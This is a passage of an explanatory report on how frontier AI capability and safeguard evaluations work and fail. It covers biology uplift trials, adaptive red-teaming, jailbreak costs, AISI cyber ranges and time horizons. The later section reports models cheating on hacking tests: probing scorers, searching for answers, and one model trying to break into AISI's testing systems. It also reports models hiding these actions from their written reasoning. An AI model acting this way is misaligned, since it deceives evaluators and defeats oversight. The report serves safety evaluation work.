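The hacking results hardly changed. After training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It completed none of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried other kinds of training and ways of choosing among several answers, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

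Spending $36 improved one model by more than 40%, while an experiment modelled on a budget of millions barely improved another. One reason is that an attacker can add less when testers have already done more to bring out a model's ability. Wei and colleagues measured their baseline with a single attempt on tasks for high school students. OpenAI's model had already been trained extensively to use tools, and the company counted a success in any of 12 attempts.

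A better scaffold could increase this small gain. The model often stopped too early, mismanaged its time or misused its tools, and scaffolding can help with all three. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that their training data included no real zero-days. Since anyone can still download the weights, someone should repeat the hacking tests with current tools.

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on how little it added to what other open-weight models could already do. It hadn't given those models the same harmful training, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison, which is an error on the side of caution. But Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that if each release is judged against the last, a series of small increases in danger could reach the High level without any single release looking like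 a big step.

### Fixed and adaptive prompts

Adaptation matters even more in tests of safeguards. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares replaying a fixed list of prompts with letting a program choose each prompt based on earlier results. One model, the challenger, writes the prompt, the target model answers, and a third model judges the answer.

The program counts the tests and failures for each type of risk. Before each test, it draws a random failure rate for each type from the range that type's record makes plausible, then tests the type with the highest draw. It therefore tests weak spots more often, but a type with few tests still has a chance of being picked because its range is wide. The challenger also has to vary things like the setting, language and format so that it doesn't keep submitting the same successful prompt.

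In one experiment the target was always Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model. Seven models took turns as challenger and judge, for a total of 49 runs. The table shows how often each judge found a failure:

| Judge | Fixed prompts | Least successful challenger | GPT-5.5 as challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.1% | 8.1% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 12.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1% | 9.7% | 77.0% |
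| GLM-5.2 | 5.5% | 12.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.1% | 11.4% | 51.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 9.0% | 67.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.8% | 9.3% | 66.0% |

Every adaptive run had a higher failure rate than any replay of the fixed prompts. The choice of challenger (the attacking model) accounted for about 74% of the variation between runs, and the choice of judge for about 6%. GPT-5.5 was the best challenger with every judge.

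These percentages don't measure how often Kimi fails in ordinary use, because the program is designed to return to whatever has failed before. Many of the failures would be useless to a criminal, since the test covers invented facts and excessive refusals as well as dangerous help. Still, two judges found no failures with the fixed prompts but found failures in about 70% of GPT-5.5's tests, so a clean result on a fixed list is very weak evidence about an attacker who adapts.

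The difference was largest for models acting as agents with simulated tools. The fixed prompts found almost no failures in that setting, while the adaptive program, using 3,200 tests per run, found many in all seven models it tested. A lab should keep its fixed prompts for comparing one model with the next, and use adaptive attackers to estimate what an outsider could find.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

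An attacker may also have to carry out the model's advice by hand. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this step with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI and the other half to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders.

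For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

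The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Assuming a 5% false-positive rate, the null result multiplies the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by 0.64/0.95, or 0.67. Someone who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. The trial is stronger evidence against a tripling, which it had a 73% chance of detecting. The same calculation lowers the probability of a tripling from 50% to 22%.

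Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. On the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it indicates that a very large benefit to novices is unlikely.

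This applies to novices who had four hours of training in using AI. Two in five never uploaded an image for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or materials. An attacker who was better at using AI, or knew enough biology to notice these mistakes, might have gained more. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

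### Trials at a computer

AI helps people much more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience worked on longer tasks, usually one each, either with AI or without it.

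Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The models were about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, yet the lower end of this interval is just above the upper end of the laboratory estimate. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one measures accuracy on questions and the other measures success in physical work. An AI lab that used the 4.16 figure to estimate how much AI helps someone make a virus would probably greatly overestimate the effect.

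The models often did better alone than with a novice, so testing a model alone may overstate what an unskilled attacker would achieve on problems like these. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which Anthropic gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude without safeguards. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) gives the group size as 8 to 10 people and lists no uplift trials for the six other companies it reviewed.

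With groups this small, one or two unusually able people can change the average considerably. A later series of Anthropic trials on virology protocols may show this. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants averaged 4.3 critical errors with that model, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may really have been less helpful than Opus 4.5, but the difference could also come from who took part.

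Anthropic had also run a laboratory pilot with eight people in 2024. It found no benefit from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, almost everyone failed. A trial can detect a difference only if some people fail and some succeed, and both teams misjudged how hard their tasks would be.

There is much less evidence of this kind for hacking. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on tasks from a national competition. Without a comparison group, the study can't separate the agent's help from the student's talent and effort. A controlled trial should be easier to run for hacking than for biology, because it needs no laboratory and a program can score the results. As models do more of the work themselves, though, an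 attacker's budget may matter more than their skill.

### Trials take longer than releases

The laboratory sessions in Hong and colleagues' trial began on 26 June 2025, and the paper appeared almost 34 weeks later, on 18 February 2026. Anthropic released its last three pairs of models at intervals of 12 and 10 weeks. At that pace, a company would release about three more models between a trial's start and its publication. Planning takes additional time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports that trials like this can take months to plan and run.

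Models can change even during the sessions. In the eight weeks of the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and participants got access to both. Opus 4.1 arrived in the final week. The trial therefore measured a changing set of models and gave participants very little time to learn to use the newest.

Anthropic's two-day planning exercises fit easily between releases, but they don't test laboratory work. Labs could use a long trial to work out how benchmark scores relate to what people achieve, then run only the benchmarks on later models. This would work for a while, but the relationship will change as people get better at using AI and the products become easier to use, so labs would have to repeat the long trial, perhaps once a year.

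In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers also urged Anthropic to expand its human-run evaluations and work with third parties on new tests for its higher biology threshold. That threshold concerns expert teams, so trials with novices provide little evidence about it.

### How large a margin to add

A lab that can't run all these experiments has to add a margin to its own scores, but that margin can't be a fixed number of percentage points. Adding 30 points to a score of 90% would exceed 100%, and adding 30 points to the 0% that two judges recorded for Kimi would still fall far short of what GPT-5.5 achieved.

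For hacking tasks that an attacker can repeat offline, a better rule is to estimate what share of the model's failures an attacker could turn into successes. Wei and colleagues found a gain equal to more than half of the failures, and the best scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time* eliminated about 70%. If a lab allowed one attempt per task with a basic scaffold, it seems reasonable to assume that an attacker would solve at least half of the tasks the model failed. A measured success rate of 60% would then count as 80%. This is only a starting point, because three further attempts by GPT-6 Astra eliminated only about a quarter of its failures on the repair tasks of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues.

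The margin for time horizons should be a multiple. If AISI's figures apply, a lab that tests with 2.5 million tokens should multiply the time horizon it measures by about seven to allow for an attacker who uses 50 million. If the lab considers a 14-hour horizon dangerous, it should then act when it measures 2 hours.

The margin can be much smaller if the lab has already trained the model on similar tasks, tried several scaffolds and raised the token budget until the score stopped rising. The few points that Wallace and colleagues gained might then be a reasonable margin for today's methods. For a novice doing laboratory biology, the model's own score may need no margin, because people in the trials achieved much less in the laboratory than the models' benchmark results suggested. The result could be quite different for an expert team, and none of these trials put experts in a laboratory.

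The lab has to test safeguards with an adaptive attack, because no margin can correct the result of a test that uses only fixed prompts. If that result is zero, any multiple of it is also zero, and the gap in the CART experiment depended almost entirely on the challenger.

Labs also can't multiply the gains from separate experiments to get their combined effect. A better scaffold and a larger budget may both fix the same failure, such as giving up too early, in which case the second adds little. They may also reinforce each other, since a good scaffold can make use of tokens that a poor one would waste. Labs can only find out by testing the combination. This is affordable for hacking tests. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, running 200 tasks ten times each costs about $20,000.

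A margin also has to cover tools that don't exist yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 25% for explaining how its assessments allow for improvements made after training. For testing, that company equips its models with the tools and scaffolds attackers could use at the time. It says automated AI research might increase capabilities later, but the reviewers wanted to know how it takes this into account. A lab could set the margin by rerunning last year's model with this year's tools and measuring the gain. It should treat that gain as a minimum for its newest model, because both AISI's budget tests and the comparison of scaffolds on GAIA suggest that more capable models can benefit more.

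## The same tests repeated on successive models

Test results also go out of date because companies keep releasing better models. To measure how quickly, testers can keep the tasks, tools and token budget the same and change only the model. AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the first two years. In late 2023, models succeeded less than 9% of the time on hacking tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience. Two years later the best models succeeded half the time. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

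A percentage is an awkward measure of pace because it can't rise above 100% and depends on which tasks the testers picked. AISI therefore also estimates time horizons.

### How AISI computes a time horizon

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI first estimates how long each task in its suite would take a human expert. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each task is self-contained and tests a particular skill, such as attacking a web application.

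A model then attempts the tasks with a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens each. Success usually becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and AISI fits a logistic curve to the results to describe how quickly it falls. The usual form of the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log2(t) − a))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the number of minutes a human needs, and the fit determines a and b. The 80% time horizon is the value of t at which p is 0.8, which is 2^((a − ln 4)/b).

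Suppose, for illustration, that a is 6 and b is 1. The model has a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a human 64 minutes, but an 80% chance only on tasks that take about 24 minutes. Both numbers describe the same model, so comparing one tester's 50% horizon with another's 80% horizon would be misleading.

AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which applies only to tasks like those in its suite.

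AISI estimates the pace of progress by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each point in time. The curve gives a doubling time, the number of months the horizon takes to double.

### Estimates of the doubling time

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of at most 8 months. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

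The fall from 8 months to 4.7 probably exaggerates how much progress sped up that winter. The later estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when reasoning models emerged, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes horizons going back to early 2023, so the earlier estimate seems to include slower years.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar pattern in its own tests, with a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's results for software engineering imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. This agreement is reassuring, but all three groups measure difficulty by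 human working time, so a flaw in that measure would affect all three estimates.

The token budget makes more difference. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. A doubling time of 4.7 months with the smaller budget would be about 2.9 months with the larger one.

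### How fast a result ages

If the horizon doubles every d months, the best model's horizon after m months is 2^(m/d) times as long as before. The table gives this factor for AISI's two estimates:

| Time since the test | 8-month doubling | 4.7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 2.8 | 5.9 |

If the best model's horizon doubled every 2.9 months, it would be about four times as long after six months. Anthropic's policy allows its public risk assessment to be seven months old by the time the next one appears. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the best model's horizon would by then be 2.8 times as long as that of the best model the assessment could have covered.

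Raising the budget to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' time horizon about sevenfold. With the horizon doubling every 4.7 months, that equals about 13 months of progress. A tester who uses 2.5 million tokens to judge what a well-funded attacker can do is therefore already about a year behind when the test is run.

These factors compare new models with old ones, so they don't apply to an attacker who keeps using an old one. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model in June has the same weights in December, and will get about the same results with the same tools and budget. AISI's trend holds tools and budget fixed, so it leaves out any gains this attacker makes from better tools or more money.

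An attacker who switches to each new model benefits from the trend if they can get past that model's safeguards. They may not have to start over when they switch. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that built on a different model's progress, which saved time and money.

Attackers who depend on open-weight models get new capabilities later. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months would put open models' horizon at 36% to 55% of that of the best closed models. Testing a closed model therefore also gives a rough forecast of what anyone will be able to download about half a year later.

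### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

The tasks behind AISI's time horizons test one skill at a time, but a real attack may require dozens of steps on many machines. AISI built cyber ranges to test these longer attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, which controls physical equipment. In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to a small, undefended network.

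In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It couldn't finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the section made up of ordinary IT systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint (a later version of the same model), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could easily be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test. Finishing Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had done it before. A lab that tests an early checkpoint therefore has a reason to test the final version too, even though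 the model's name hasn't changed.

AISI expected cyber ranges without defences to become too easy, so it built harder ones. Its hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network has separate corporate, management and research sections, with protections such as signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on its computers. The model has to obtain an administrator's credential for the research section. AISI gave the model no hints and planted no route to the goal.

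AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two models had. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of successful runs, shown here with the results for the earlier ranges:

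| Range | Model | Runs finished successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
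| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An infrastructure problem ended a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run early. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The medians for GPT-6.2 Astra were 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but at 95% confidence that is compatible with a success rate as low as 78%. All twelve runs attacked the same network, so they are much better evidence of how reliable the model is there than of how many other networks it could break into.

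AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. At the 4.7-month rate, the best model's horizon doubles in about the time it takes to build such a range. A range that is just too hard for the best model when work begins will probably be solvable by the time it is finished. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI kept raising its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them.

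### What the Zero Energy result leaves out

Some features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no login details. Automated protections were running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a set of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

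The lack of defenders may be the most important of these. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on several kinds of simulated network, first without defenders and then with AI agents defending them. Their success rates were 41% to 100% without defenders and 0% to 55% with them. The best attacker in that study was Claude Opus 4.6, so the Astra models might do better. Still, a result from an undefended range doesn't show how well a model would attack a defended network.

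Other features of the tests probably made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access or human help, and AISI didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker. Better scaffolds or larger budgets might also have made them faster or cheaper. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling".

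Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the range's security, cautions that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expects open-weight models with similar hacking ability during 2027.

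These caveats matter more for judging attackers than for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, in which case the head start can't explain why that model always failed and its successors always succeeded.

### How saturation distorts a trend

Fitting a logistic curve can't show the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80% unless the model fails some tasks. The longest task in AISI's suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. Such results can't distinguish a horizon slightly beyond the longest task from one many times longer, so AISI's margins of error for the newest models extend far upwards.

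Saturation can also make progress seem to slow down. Suppose five models come out at five-month intervals, and their true horizons are 3, 6, 12, 24 and 48 hours. A suite with no tasks longer than 12 hours might give 3, 6, 12, 12 and 12. A trend line through the true figures has a doubling time of five months, but a line through the measured ones has a doubling time of ten, so progress appears half as fast as it is.

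The tests that Irregular ran on Astra show how an easy test can understate the gap between models. On the short network attack tasks, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, so no successor could have beaten Sol by more than six percentage points. Astra solved two and a half times as many of the harder FrontierCyber challenges as Sol did.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0% on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%. AISI can't tell from these scores how close GPT-5.6 Sol came or how much harder a range GPT-6.2 Astra could handle. The Last Ones was more informative because its 32 steps distinguished Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, even though both usually failed to finish. Cost and time can still distinguish models that always succeed. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell by 61% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell by 64%.

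### Replacing a test without losing the series

A harder test leaves room for scores to rise, but its results can't be compared directly with those from earlier tests, so 6 successes in 10 on The Last Ones and 12 in 12 on Zero Energy can't be plotted as one trend. AISI plans to isolate Zero Energy's network better and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. These changes will correct the accidental head start, but AISI will have to rerun the Astra models to compare them with later ones.

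Company documents have the same problem. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not directly comparable with those in the Astra card, because its policies, datasets and grading change. The Astra card includes older models, but in their latest versions, so their scores may differ from those published at launch because either the test or the model has changed. OpenAI also retired its saturated hacking tests, which ended those series of scores.

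The best remedy is to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while. Each overlap should include several models and many tasks, because progress is uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Its first results on the new range, Zero Energy, cover only OpenAI's models, but it plans to test other companies' models. Mythos Preview is the obvious one to add, because it would connect Zero Energy to The Last Ones.

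Rerunning old models also helps separate progress in models from progress in tools. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a scaffold and raised a model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. Its best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised one needed. If AISI had introduced that scaffold together with a new model, readers might have credited the whole gain to the model. Testing an old model with both scaffolds would avoid this. Open-weight models are especially suitable because a tester can keep an exact copy that no company can change or withdraw.

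Testers also have to keep the tasks private to limit contamination. AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which serves this purpose too. But this means outsiders can't check whether those tasks are good.

Active defenders would make ranges more realistic, but RAND points out that such tests are much more complex and expensive. Testers would also need to keep at least one defender fixed to measure the attacker's progress. In one scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a small model detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, while a frontier model took about two hours. If testers upgraded the defender whenever they tested a new attacker, the attacker's score might stay the same while both improved.

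### How long experts need to defeat safeguards

AISI also tests safeguards repeatedly, recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By late 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked answers about biological misuse. Unlocking such answers in the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

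These two results shouldn't be extrapolated into a trend. Another increase of the same size over the next six months would have brought the time to almost 300 hours. Yet in May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's red team had recently got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This doesn't mean that safeguards had weakened, because the system and subject were different. AISI has found that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biology, which is one of the best defended areas.

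Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. AISI found that general ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort seems to matter much more, so, unlike with time horizons, evaluators can't estimate how outdated a safeguard result is from its age. The result can stay accurate for months or become obsolete when someone publishes a new jailbreak.

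Hours of expert work are also an unstable measure of how hard a safeguard is to defeat, because red-teamers learn from each system they attack and their tools improve. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way of generating universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems. If better tools halve the work, a safeguard that has become twice as hard to defeat will take the same number of hours as before. AISI also reports what it finds to the company, which tries to fix it, so repeating the same attack would mainly test the fix.

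A fixed search is easier to repeat on later models. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, built one from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one with these methods would cost more than $14,200.

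The search can't show how much a jailbreak would cost with a new technique. Attackers can choose which model to attack, and many will pick the cheapest one capable enough for their purpose. If Grok 4.5 can do what they need, Claude's safeguards won't stop them, however strong those safeguards are.

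## Errors in the tests themselves

Comparing test scores makes sense only if testers record each result correctly. Testers who checked their own results have found models that got credit for tasks they didn't do, which makes them look stronger than they are, and models that failed tasks they could have done, which makes them look weaker. The second error is more dangerous for a lab deciding how much protection a model needs.

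### Cheating on hacking tasks

In July 2026 AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models cheat in tests of their hacking skills. Five models had to find a flag, a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated system. Each task had rules and a limit on what the model could attack. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model violated either to take a shortcut, such as searching the internet for a solution or probing the scoring software for the answer. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

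Another AI model read the full record of each run and flagged cheating. AISI revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts by all five models: GPT-5.4 in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute, AISI, found no clear link between cheating and capability and thinks training methods matter more.

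AISI calls these rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. As a hypothetical example, if it caught 80% of cases and raised no false alarms, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 18%. False alarms would inflate the measured rates, so the rates are lower bounds only if AISI succeeded in making false alarms rare.

The cheating rates count attempts, many of which may have failed. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores. But reviewers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated, because models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They can't rely on its written reasoning either. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87% of cases. Reviewers therefore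 have to study what the model did, which takes time that a fast release schedule may not allow. Cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

When testers find a cheat, they have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, passes 12 by cheating and fails 38. Its score is 62% if the cheats count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. The share it could solve without cheating is somewhere in between, because it might have solved some of the 12 legitimately.

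When a model cheats by breaking into the scoring system, its score overstates the skill being tested. But the model has still shown that it can break into a system, and an attacker could use that skill without caring about the test's rules. Finding a published solution is less useful to an attacker, because people rarely publish instructions for breaking into a particular company.

### Leaked hints and weak scoring

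A model can also pick up an unintended hint. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model saw five proteins and had to identify those that bind to a target. OpenAI didn't tell the model that exactly one did. OpenAI reports that some unfinished versions of its models worked this out from the name of a variable in the test environment, which contained the phrase "single_true".

If a model gets credit only for naming exactly the right proteins, the hint could raise a random guesser's score from about 3% (1 in 31) to 20% (1 in 5), against OpenAI's threshold of 30%. The hint didn't inflate Astra's final result, which was 0%. OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts and is retiring the test.

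OpenAI is also retiring a test of DNA design, for a different reason. Another AI model scored the designs by predicting how strongly they would bind, and nobody checked the predictions in a laboratory. A model could score well by learning the predictor's mistakes, and OpenAI expects this to become harder to distinguish from real skill. Like the remembered flaw in ExploitBench, such faults make a model look stronger than it is.

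ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models must turn known software flaws into working exploits, had a similar weakness when OpenAI ran it in July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says its understanding is that OpenAI's scorer didn't check how a model had obtained the flag, so a model could have passed without exploiting anything. When OpenAI tested Astra, it counted a success only if an AI judge confirmed that the exploit used the intended flaw.

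### Refusals counted as failures

Refusals make a model look weaker. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people learn through laboratory work. The threshold is 80%, the score obtained by giving the most common expert answer to each question.

Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, got 6 wrong and declined to fully answer 16. It scored 63.33% with refusals counted as failures and 90% with refusals counted as successes.

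The true figure is almost certainly between the two scores. Blind guessing would get about 4 of the 16 refused questions right and raise the score to 70%, while getting all 16 right is unlikely for a model that missed 6 of the 44 it answered. If Astra had done as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would have scored about 86%. It needed only 10 of the 16 to reach the threshold, so it probably would have passed, though the refused questions may be harder than the rest.

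OpenAI reports both scores for all four of its tests for the High level in biology:

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

Only on the tacit knowledge test does the treatment of refusals determine whether Astra passes.

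Counting refusals as successes is cautious when judging one model, but it makes comparisons between models unreliable because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training.

A helpful-only model, which is trained not to refuse, largely avoids the problem, and OpenAI used one in its tests for the Critical level. But that training may also change the model's abilities. The helpful-only version of Astra did slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting which viruses would enter cells (0.45 against 0.42), and slightly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in a protein (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI runs both versions and uses the higher score.

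### Faulty graders and impossible tasks

A grader can also reject correct answers. SEC-bench Pro asks models to find flaws in browser engines, and its public grader is supposed to check that the model found the right flaw. OpenAI found that the grader couldn't reliably trace a crash to the code responsible, which limited scores. OpenAI had used this grader for GPT-5.6 Sol's system card. For Astra's, it added an AI agent that examines the model's work and checks whether repairing the faulty code makes the attack fail. Part of the difference between Sol's score in the first card and Astra's in the second therefore comes from the improved grader.

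Impossible tasks lower scores as well. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of ExploitGym had never been solved by any model. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect model would score 78%, and a model that solved half of the possible tasks would score 39%. Some may be very hard rather than impossible, so removing all of them could hide future progress.

Impossible tasks encourage cheating, which can raise scores. In AISI's study, one model was given a task that nobody could have solved because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. A benchmark with many impossible tasks can therefore understate the ability of an honest model and overstate that of one that cheats without getting caught.

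### Models that recognise a test

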